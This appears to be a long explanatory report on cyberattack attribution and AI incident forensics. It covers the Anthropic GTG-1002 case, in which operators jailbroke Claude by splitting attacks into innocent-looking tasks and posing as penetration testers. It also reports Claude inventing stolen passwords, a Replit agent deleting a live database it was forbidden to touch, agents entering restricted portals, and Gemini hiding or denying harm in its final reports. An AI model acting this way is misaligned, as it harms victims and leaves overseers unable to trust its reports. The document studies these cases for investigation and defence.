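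Governments can also draw on intercepted messages, informants and satellite pictures. Investigators of Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins at American government agencies that came to light in 1998, checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Such sources helped them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, but that certainty often rests on evidence that states are especially reluctant to publish.

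Publishing the evidence for an attribution is a political decision. An agency that does so may lose its source, and the attackers will change their methods, but if it reveals nothing, everyone has to take its word. Mandiant, an American security company, went unusually far in 2013 when it accused a Chinese army unit of stealing from at least 141 organisations and released more than 3,000 technical indicators of the group's activity. China's government called the accusation groundless, and the head of a rival firm complained that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits or planted clues. Defenders could use the indicators regardless of who was right, and the group's activity stopped for 41 days.

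A government may also choose not to publicly name an attacker it has identified. Davis and colleagues observe that the United States never officially blamed China for the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management, though most people assumed China was responsible. The lack of government confirmation is therefore only weak evidence against a company's accusation.

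### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts are rarely certain, so they need a way to express how sure they are. American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates them. The directive separates two judgements that people combine in everyday speech.

Likelihood is the probability that something happened or will happen. In the directive, "likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. Confidence is how well supported a judgement is, given factors such as the number and quality of sources and how much the reasoning depends on assumptions. Someone who has examined a coin carefully can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst with a single, untested informant might think it very likely that a certain group broke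 into a bank but have low confidence in that estimate.

Under the directive, analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers would confuse the two. They must also explain where the uncertainty comes from, separate information from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and name developments that would change their minds. These rules are sensible, but researchers at the National Intelligence University point out that the directive never defined the levels of confidence, so agencies use them inconsistently. Private companies have no common scale for confidence.

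To an outsider, "high confidence" therefore mainly means that the analysts are satisfied with their evidence. Whether the outsider should be satisfied too depends on the analysts' record, what they stand to gain and how much of the evidence they show.

### Sony Pictures, 2014

In November 2014, attackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and leaked unreleased films, private emails and employees' personal data. They later demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government.

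The FBI gave three technical reasons for blaming North Korea. The program that wiped the computers resembled earlier programs that the bureau believed North Koreans had written. Internet addresses written into the program had communicated with addresses linked to North Korea. The attackers' tools also resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The bureau said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources.

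Many security researchers were unconvinced, with some reason. Criminals copy one another's code, and an attacker can route traffic through a hijacked computer anywhere in the world. Davis and colleagues report that the Sony attackers controlled their malware through computers they had taken over in several countries, including mail servers and machines at gaming companies and educational institutions. The attackers' first messages had asked for money without mentioning the film. Norse, a security company, suspected a disgruntled former employee.

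In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the attackers had sometimes been sloppy and connected directly from IP addresses that only North Koreans used. The New York Times reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks for years before the attack. That access would explain why the government was so sure North Korea was responsible but gave so little detail about its evidence.

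In 2016, private companies working together as Operation Blockbuster reported that they had traced the Sony malware to a group they called Lazarus, which had attacked many other targets. They did not name a government.

The Justice Department brought fuller charges only in September 2018, when it unsealed a complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. In an affidavit of nearly 180 pages, an FBI agent traced a chain of email and social media accounts. The attackers had used some of them to research Sony's staff and send them malware. Those accounts were linked by shared devices and addresses to accounts that Park had used openly in his job at a company the FBI described as a front for the North Korean government. The agent also connected the same accounts and malware to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and to WannaCry, an extortion program that hit hospitals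 and businesses worldwide in 2017.

Park has never stood trial, and North Korea denies that he exists, so no court has tested the affidavit. It is still far better evidence than the public had in 2014, because outsiders can check each step for errors. The sceptics were right that the FBI had published too little to prove its case, although they were almost certainly wrong to think that someone else had done it. For nearly four years, outsiders could not tell whether the FBI had blamed the wrong culprit or had only published too little of its evidence.

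### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

A destructive program attacked the organisers' computers as the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics began in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. It took down the official website and the stadium's wireless network, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers at Cisco named it Olympic Destroyer. Within days, different analysts had found that its code resembled that of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

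The best clue seemed to point to Lazarus. Programs built with Microsoft's tools contain a block of data, the Rich header, that records which versions of the tools built them. Olympic Destroyer's header exactly matched that of an earlier Lazarus program. Few people knew the header existed, let alone thought of faking it, so the match looked almost conclusive.

Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the programmers had used tools from the late 1990s, but the program referred to a software library that did not exist when those tools came out. Somebody had evidently copied the header from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky announced this in March 2018. By then the Washington Post had reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russian military spies, who had tried to make the attack look North Korean. In October 2020 the United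 States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia denied involvement, and none of the officers has stood trial.

The Cipher Brief, an American publication on national security, suggests that attackers may plant false clues to undermine the public's confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond, even when intelligence agencies can recognize the clues as false. Three years before the Olympics, attackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. People believed Islamic State was responsible partly because a Western broadcaster was the sort of target they expected it to choose. FireEye, an American security company, later traced the servers, malware and timestamps to a Russian group.

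The Kaspersky researchers caught the forgery because the forger had changed one thing and left everything around it unchanged. A more careful forger might have escaped notice, so nobody knows how often such forgeries succeed. Analysts can protect themselves somewhat by preferring clues that are hard to fake and by checking whether several independent clues agree. They can also release the malware, as happened here, so that a rival company can examine it.

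### Plans for a neutral attribution body

Disputes like the one over Sony led to proposals for an international body that would decide who was behind major attacks. Writers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested a council of states in 2014. Microsoft proposed an intergovernmental body in 2016, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention". Microsoft also paid for the RAND study, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*, but RAND's researchers recommended something quite different from Microsoft's proposal.

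Davis and colleagues proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium with no government members. Its 20 to 40 members would be experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. When a victim asked for help, a team of often fewer than ten would investigate, and other members would look for flaws in the findings. The consortium would then publish its evidence with a level of confidence, but would not punish anyone.

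They left governments out of the consortium because governments often rely on evidence they will not show, accuse one another for political purposes, and would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hacking.

Rid and Buchanan's argument about intelligence sources is the obvious objection to a body without states. If only states can solve the hardest cases, such a body will fail at them, and those may be the cases people most want solved. Davis and colleagues partly accepted this. Their consortium could announce that a case needed government intelligence, and could consider information a government volunteered. But relying on secret information would bring back the original problem, because the consortium would be vouching for something it could not show.

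A body like the IAEA would need a treaty, because its inspectors depend on states having agreed to one, and the United States had said that it would not support an arms-control treaty for cyberspace. RAND's consortium would need no state's consent and could start sooner, but it would have no power to demand log files. It would also have to persuade people that it was neutral while drawing members from companies such as Microsoft, Kaspersky and Huawei, which all have home governments and customers to consider. The RAND study discusses funding only briefly.

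Neither the consortium nor Microsoft's agency was ever created. The CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 with money from Microsoft and others, mostly helps victims and documents attacks. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a later government panel, focused more on why defences had failed. Mueller wrote in 2018 that no internationally recognised forensic process existed and that attribution usually rested on limited evidence and the reputation of whoever announced it. Kaspersky researchers, writing on the company's site Securelist, looked for gradual ways to make technical attribution more open, given the limits of international schemes. Kuehn (2023) was still urging governments to show their evidence. There was therefore no neutral body to check AI companies' claims when they began naming attackers.

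### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

An AI company's attribution came under close scrutiny when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a 13-page report, and a shorter summary on 13 November 2025. The company wrote that in mid-September it had detected a group, which it called GTG-1002, using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

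A human operator chose each target. The group's own software then divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several instances of Claude. The operators jailbroke Claude by giving it jobs that each looked legitimate by themselves and by claiming to work for security companies that were testing a client's defences. People approved certain steps, such as the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

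Anthropic is probably the best source on what the operators asked and what Claude tried to do, because it held the conversations. The report describes each phase and gives rough times. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Anthropic gave much less support for its attribution. In the summary, it assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. In the full report, it stated this as fact, with no level of confidence. Neither document gives reasons for the attribution or considers another explanation. Directive 203 would require an American intelligence analyst to do both.

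The phrase also changed meaning in news coverage. The English version of heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* said the Chinese government was "highly likely" to have funded the group. That states a likelihood and adds a claim about funding that Anthropic had not made.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

The most common complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it offered nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products already detected the techniques it described. A security specialist known as djnn wrote that it did not identify the hacking tools, and that readers could verify very little of it. The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted it with a report that the security company Volexity had published the previous month, which included indicators for another group that Volexity believed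 was using AI.

Mike Bell, the founder of a security company, wrote *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* for SC Media within a day of the announcement. He noted that Anthropic had not explained how it attributed the attack and that no government agency or victim had yet confirmed the account. He thought that the attack was technically plausible and that the missing evidence did not make the attribution wrong.

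Others suspected the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would get rid of freely available models. Meta published such models, so he had an interest of his own. Anthropic also had something to gain from the story, which presented its product as powerful and carefully watched. But it had to admit that spies had tricked that product into attacking real organisations, which a company would be unlikely to invent.

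Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the missing reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored attackers, and that its targets matched the presumed goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to be inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said that he could not disclose everything. Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly.

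The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, depending on details that Klein did not give. A shared private server would mean far more than a shared commercial hosting company. The working hours are the sort of clue that Rid and Buchanan call easy to fake. How analysts interpret the choice of targets depends on what they already believe about Chinese intelligence, much as the choice of TV5Monde once seemed to fit Islamic State. Several clues that agree are still better than one, and Anthropic may well have had a good case. Its position was roughly that of the FBI in December 2014, except that Anthropic had no long public record of attributing attacks to governments.

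Private sharing solves part of this problem, because the companies that received the indicators could search their own systems for the same attackers and presumably would have noticed if the indicators were nonsense. But this doesn't help outsiders judge the attribution unless one of those companies says publicly what it found.

Some researchers wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when China has good models of its own. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group wanting secrecy would probably build something in-house. She suggested that the attackers might have wanted to be noticed, to send Washington a message. After Olympic Destroyer, it is also reasonable to ask whether someone else wanted China to be blamed. Nobody has produced evidence for either idea. A simpler explanation is that the hackers wanted the tool that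 worked best and did not expect to get caught.

### How much did Claude do?

Critics doubted the figure of 80 to 90% nearly as much as the attribution. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cyber defence agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that readers still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers were getting what they wanted so readily from models that hallucinated and refused requests for everyone else.

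Anthropic did not define its headline percentage, describing it at different points as a share of tactical operations, of total effort and of the campaign. In the two examples with times, the human share is at most about 14% (ten minutes against one hour of Claude's work, or 20 minutes against two hours). That fits the headline figure, but it covers only time spent during an attack. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people had done it. He also estimated that the same campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That estimate is more useful than the percentage for judging how much capability the attackers gained, though it is still Anthropic's own.

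The summary also initially misstated the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person typing, so the correction didn't change the conclusion, but Bell had already repeated the wrong figure in his column. A reader with access to the data could have caught the mistake earlier.

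Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A transcript in which Claude says it has entered a database therefore shows that Claude wrote those words and perhaps ran certain commands, but not that it got in. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" a handful of intrusions but did not explain how. It may have checked with the victims, since it told some of them about the attacks, or it may have inferred success from data the tools returned.

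Little public corroboration has appeared since. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, attributes the campaign to a group with a "likely China nexus". This wording is more cautious than Anthropic's original, but the entry restates Anthropic's account and so adds no independent evidence. No victim or government appears to have publicly confirmed the attribution. By September 2026 Anthropic itself had softened its wording to "suspected state-sponsored" without explaining why. It may have become less sure, or it may just have adopted a more careful style.

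### The September 2026 misuse report

Anthropic appears to have acted on some of the criticism. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and runs to 154 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The report lists indicators for several groups, including internet addresses that attackers used, and names their malware. It also reproduces snippets of malicious code and prompts, as the Associated Press noted in a story carried by the radio station WDBO.

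In its account of GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking group, Anthropic named the group's programs for Windows, Android and iPhones, gave one operator's nickname, and described how the group had hijacked hotel wireless networks to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had published its own account of the hotel method in July 2026. Anthropic called its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a unit of Russian intelligence. That is a weak claim, since evidence can be consistent with several culprits, but here readers can at least compare the two companies' work.

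Anthropic was also more specific about the members of another group, GTG-10007, whom it described as Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. It identified two as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province and said that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The group collected material that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but all the intrusions its members carried out by hand targeted victims inside China. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not state that the government had ordered it, and that restraint seems right given the mixed evidence.

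The report also undermines an argument that investigators have used for years. Analysts could once reason, as they did about Stuxnet, that only a well-funded state could have carried out an elaborate attack. Anthropic's investigators now write that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible, because lone criminals with AI can run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. This applies to their own earlier work too. The GTG-1002 report had presented the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and readers in 2025 might have taken that as support for blaming a state. It counts for less now. (Stuxnet is still a special case, because AI does not supply uranium centrifuges to practise on.)

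Stolen API keys make attribution even harder. Customers reach Claude through an API key, which works like a password for software, and thieves collect keys that careless customers leave in public code. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners. A developer that traced such an attack only as far as the account would accuse a victim instead of the attacker.

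### What the developer, the victim and the government can see

Traditional investigators find files and logins on a hacked network and have to guess at the attackers' purpose, but the developer of an AI model used in the attack can read the instructions the operators gave it. If an operator tells Claude to collect the emails of drone manufacturers, the motive is much clearer than it would be from the malware alone, although operators can lie to Claude too. The developer can also see when the operators worked, in what language, from which IP addresses and, if the account is really theirs, how they paid.

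Anthropic can directly observe only what happens on its own service. It acknowledged in the GTG-1002 report that it could see how the attackers used Claude, but could not directly observe what they did with other models or by hand, or what happened to the stolen data afterwards. It also learns only about the attackers it detects. For one analysis, it used 832 accounts that it had banned over a year for cyber misuse, which it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Those accounts may not resemble the ones that went undetected.

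Victims see the logins, altered files and missing data, but they usually can't tell whether the attackers used AI. Volexity inferred with high confidence that a group it was tracking used language models, because the attackers made nonsensical decisions, worked very fast and ran a surprising variety of campaigns. Its researchers admitted that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. An AI developer with records of the group's account could have answered the question in minutes. Governments may have access to the victims' networks and intelligence on the attackers, but they can't see the prompts without the developer's help.

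Anthropic's records and those of the affected organisations could therefore be used to check each other's weakest claims. If Claude ran a command against a company's server at 10:42 and the server's own log shows the same command at the same time, the intrusion was real and Claude was part of it. If Claude reported a stolen password and the server shows only a failed login, the report was one of the fabrications. The comparison would establish how many of the break-ins succeeded and how much of the work came through Claude, but not who employed the operators. Anthropic says it notified the organisations affected by GTG-1002, so both sets of records probably existed for at least a few of them, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

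## What logs and other records of an AI system can show

AI systems produce records constantly, but different companies hold different parts of them, and some are gone within a day. For example, Anthropic and the organisations that GTG-1002 attacked can compare their records only if both kept them.

### What an AI system leaves behind

The records a chatbot leaves are mostly text. Agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools such as a web browser or a command line, leave more records because their actions often reach other computers. The retention periods in this table come from OpenAI's documentation for business customers and from *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), a study of an assistant called OpenClaw.

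| Record | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The developer or provider, and often the firm that built the service | Up to 30 days by default in OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs; some stored conversations last until the customer deletes them |
| System instructions | Whoever wrote them | Until the next edit, unless someone saves old versions |
| Safety classifier decisions | The developer | Up to 30 days, in the same OpenAI logs |
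| Tool calls and their results | Whoever runs the software around the model; the service at the other end may have its own log | OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours but keeps transcripts on disk |
| Model version and settings | The developer; outsiders may see only a version name | Until the developer changes them, possibly without notice |
| Stored memory and searchable documents | The user or the deploying firm | Each update can overwrite what was there before |

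OpenAI may keep its logs longer if the law requires it or to protect someone from harm.

Investigators of ordinary computers copy the memory before the disk because the memory disappears first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems. The model's working state on the chip comes first, since the next request may overwrite it. The context window, which is the complete text the model received for one request, comes second. It includes the system prompt and any documents the software looked up, and it usually disappears when the request ends unless someone logs it. The weights and training data come last because they last longest.

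The context window is often the most useful record in a dispute over a jailbreak, because it contains everything that could have influenced the model's response. A user's screenshot shows only part of it. In the Grok episode of May 2025, users' screenshots did not show the system prompt, which was the part that explained Grok's replies.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the records that disappear fastest exist only if somebody set up logging before the incident. They add that the longer-lasting records are often the most useful for explaining what happened, but the developer usually holds them, out of reach of the people who were harmed.

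### Full, partial and outputs-only access

A process model published in August 2026 sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access means having the weights, the training data and the record of how the developer produced the model. Grey-box access covers the logs, prompts, documents and tool calls of a deployed system, but not the model itself. With black-box access, an investigator sees only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. Real cases are often mixtures, such as when an investigator has the weights but not the training data.

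The model then covers collection, preservation, analysis and reporting for each kind of access. Its hypothetical case of a financial assistant that steered clients towards a fraudulent product shows how much the results differ between kinds of access.

The developer copies and signs the weights, along with the data it used in the model's later training. It traces the steering to poisoned examples in that data.

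The firm saves its logs, prompts, customer histories and tool calls, along with a snapshot of the document store. Its investigators find that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the payment checks ran as configured.

The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It saves the transcripts and the version name, then learns that the developer has already updated the model. Experiments on a substitute model can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but not whether the original model or its inputs caused it.

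The firm's final report gives high confidence to the poisoned data, medium confidence to its own account of the deployment, and low confidence to the behaviour seen from outside. This ranking reasonably reflects how much each party could see, but it is a poor guide to what an outsider should believe, because only the developer can check the finding rated highest. That finding would deserve high confidence once somebody else had repeated it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently. In a real dispute, the developer might also prefer to blame whoever supplied the data.

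The regulator's main problem was that it could not tell which model it was testing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term "model version attestation" for the tool that was missing, a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Such a link could have settled whether Pliny's disputed outputs came from Fable 5. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their whole workflow as a first scaffold, and nobody has yet tested it on a collection of real investigations.

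### What to log and what to disclose

Ezell and colleagues make more specific recommendations about records, separating what every incident report should include from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

A report should give the exact version of the model and the system, the tools involved and their versions, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It can include logs with personal details removed.

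Companies should retain the full inputs and outputs of every component, not only the model, with timestamps. In a case like EchoLeak, the final answer shows only the leak. A filter's log would show whether the filter missed the malicious email or flagged it and another component let it through. These two failures would need different repairs. Companies should also keep a history of changes to the training and the surrounding software, and a record of each tool's state before, during and after the incident. In serious cases, investigators may need supervised access to the version of the model involved in the incident.

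If Microsoft had disclosed records of this kind for EchoLeak, outsiders could have judged whether its fix addressed the cause. But the recommendations are voluntary, and complete logs contain a lot of other people's private information.

### What investigators recovered from OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It sends requests to a language model, often a commercial one on a company's servers, and carries out the resulting actions on the user's machine. Gruber and Hilgert read its source code and installed it on a virtual computer. They copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

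The transcripts were the richest source, containing the user's messages, the model's replies, and each tool call with its result. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenClaw renames the file, so an investigator can still read it. An investigator who arrives within two days can also check the transcript against the runtime logs. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript.

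Logs and transcripts can help investigators separate misuse from system failure. Investigators can often trace an action back to a user's message, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier output. But when the main agent hands a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the "user". Anyone who read only that transcript might blame a person for a request that came from the main agent. Transcripts can also include text that the user never saw, so they don't prove what the user knew.

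The record had some gaps even with the whole disk available. OpenClaw did not store the complete context window. For several leading models it received only summaries of the reasoning, and other research has found that models' written reasoning often omits things that influenced their answers. OpenClaw also behaved differently from run to run. When asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of notes, so the lack of a scheduled job doesn't show that nobody asked for a reminder.

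Gruber and Hilgert tested one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and examined only the disk. OpenClaw changes quickly, so later versions may be arranged differently.

### Proving that nobody altered a record

A record is more useful in a dispute if its holder can show that it is the original. Investigators do this with a chain of custody, a record of who held a piece of evidence and proof that it was not altered. They record a file's hash (a digital fingerprint of its contents) when they collect it, store the file where nobody can overwrite it, and write down every transfer. This works well for a model's weights but is harder for a document store that changes daily, because the hash can verify only what the store contained when it was copied.

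*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) applies the idea to agents that pass work to one another, possibly between companies. Its software turns what it observes into separate records, such as a request or a fetched web address, and adds links showing which records belong together. It calculates a hash for every record and link, then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single hash, called the root, remains. If someone later changes a record, its hash changes, and so does every hash calculated from it, including the root.

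The software then signs the root with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recalculate the root offline and check the signature, without access to either company's systems.

The team ran 240 tests, with 20 suspicious and 20 harmless runs for each of six kinds of suspicious event. The software flagged all 120 suspicious runs and none of the harmless ones. But the small language model chose the same action every time within each group of 20, so the 240 runs amount to only about a dozen different situations, all on one laptop. The team also left systematic tests with altered records for later, which is an odd omission for a tamper-detection system, although the hashing and signature methods are standard.

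Alshammari and colleagues are clear about what a valid signature does not prove:

- why an action occurred
- who was responsible for it
- that the software captured every relevant event
- that the captured records were true in the first place

Whether a log is complete and accurate matters most when the company under suspicion runs the recording software and holds the signing key. The company could leave out an event or record a false one, and then sign the log. If xAI had signed its log of prompt edits on 14 May 2025, outsiders could have checked that nobody changed the log afterwards, but not that it was complete or who had actually made the edits.

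A company could also hand over an older record with a valid signature. Investigators can catch this if they have an independent note of which root to expect. The record would therefore be more convincing if the company deposited each root with an outsider straight away, and the outsider would not need to see the contents.

### Zero retention and the 30-day rule

Under a zero data retention contract, the developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, since data that isn't kept can't be stolen or misread, but investigators can't examine it either. Ezell and colleagues suggest offering such contracts only to carefully selected customers. For everyone else, they recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an agent does riskier work.

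When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it stopped letting customers opt out of data retention for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of retention on every platform that sells them. Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through, and each may look harmless on its own. Anthropic says that its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

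The rule also affects who holds the evidence. Anthropic says that when a customer uses the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored data stays in that cloud. But AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers instruct it, through a setting, to retain data and share it with the model's developer as the developer requires. These two descriptions don't make clear how much Anthropic could examine without Amazon's help.

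Keeping records for 30 days may be long enough to detect an attack, but it is a short time for resolving a dispute about one. Fable 5 was on the market for less than four days in June, and by 12 July the 30 days had passed for everything business customers had sent it in that time. After that, anyone checking whether a China-linked group had used the jailbreak would have depended on records Anthropic had set aside for an investigation or because the law required it.

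In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated software looks for patterns across a customer's requests, while the content stays on the customer's own computers or under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The announcement didn't name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's logging requirement.

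In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and send alerts to the customer, without requiring Anthropic's staff to review anything. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period, including for the new Fable 5.2, but eligible customers could temporarily use these models with zero retention.

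These arrangements are better for investigators than plain zero retention because the records exist, but the customer controls them. A customer whose API key was stolen is a victim and will probably want to help. If the suspect is one of the customer's employees, or the customer's own agent did the damage, the customer decides what to share unless a court orders it to hand over more. A developer accused of weak safeguards might also be unable to clear itself, because it no longer holds the conversation.

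### Replaying an incident

A complete log shows what happened before the harm, but not necessarily what caused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who only reads a transcript cannot tell a cause from something that happened to occur alongside it. To find out, an investigator can replay the situation many times with one element changed. (Britain's AI Security Institute has done this with a real incident.)

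In an invented example, a shop's agent enters a supplier's server without permission while collecting prices. The user's message included the line "do whatever it takes to get the full list". The developer blames that line, and the user says the agent would have broken in anyway. An investigator restores the recorded situation and runs the agent 100 times with the line and 100 times with harmless text of the same length in its place.

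Suppose the agent enters the server 62 times with the line and 3 times without it. The gap is 59 percentage points. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of runs in each group, gives:

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = 1.96 × √[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.03 × 0.97)/100] ≈ 0.10

The true gap is therefore probably between about 49 and 69 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation, and the result suggests that the instruction caused the gap.

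Now suppose the agent breaks in 58 times without the line. The gap is only 4 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the line may still have an effect, anywhere from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18. But the agent breaks in more than half the time with or without the line, which suggests that the cause is in the system. That might mean the model, its permissions or some other text it received. The investigator could narrow the range with more runs, but halving the margin takes four times as many.

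Neither result proves or rules out a jailbreak. In the first case, the line led to the break-in, but there may have been no safeguard for it to get past. The user may also have meant only that the agent should keep trying. The classifier's records would help show whether there was a safeguard, but not what the user meant. In the second case, another part of the conversation could have got past the safeguards, and the comparison would not reveal this because that part was present in both sets of runs.

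The replacement text is there because removing a line also shortens the prompt, which might itself change the result. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a similar precaution for testing a single action. The investigator replaces the action and lets the agent continue, then restores the original action and lets the agent continue from there again. Without the second set of runs, the investigator could mistake an effect of restarting the agent for an effect of the new action.

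In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for incidents on which they had only public reports. They built 108 replications of 96 incidents, nearly all with a control version that lacked the reported cause. One was based on a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had forbidden any changes. The software's tests used the live database in the replication and a temporary one in the control. Current models deleted the live data in about half of the replication runs and in none of the 15 control runs.

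Another replication, which was close to the invented case, was based on an OpenAI agent's access to Australian government health portals. The team built an imitation portal with a saved login in the browser. Five models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs and in none of the 30 control runs. Across all the replications, the five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs.

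The team judged harm by checking files and databases rather than asking the agent. Asking the agent would have been unreliable, because Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

Wang and colleagues found that 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in their collection had no attacker, so harm does not necessarily mean that somebody bypassed a safeguard. The finding does not show that misuse is rare, because they excluded incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious.

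### When a replay misleads

Replaying prompts is informative only under the original conditions. Anthropic now uses a newer classifier with Fable 5, so a refusal of Amazon's June prompts today would be no evidence about what happened in June. The developer may still have the old model and settings, but an outsider usually has to ask for them.

The tools and their surroundings change too. The supplier might have repaired its server since the break-in, or the agent might have saved new notes. Public reports often omit such details. In the first round, 51 of the 108 replications failed with the five models. Of these, 23 then worked with older or weaker models and no other change. Another 16 worked after the team gave the agents more time or restored missing details, such as the fact that a chat window loads images automatically and so can send data to an attacker. The other 12 never worked.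 Wang and colleagues rightly say that a failed replication does not show that a report is false.

The headline success rate of 89% includes later attempts, so the first-round figure, 57 of 108 (53%), is a better guide to how often a rebuilt incident recurs with current models. Even a success shows only that the reported cause can produce the harm, not that it did so in the original case. A few harmless runs also prove little, because after 15 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%.

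Replays can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

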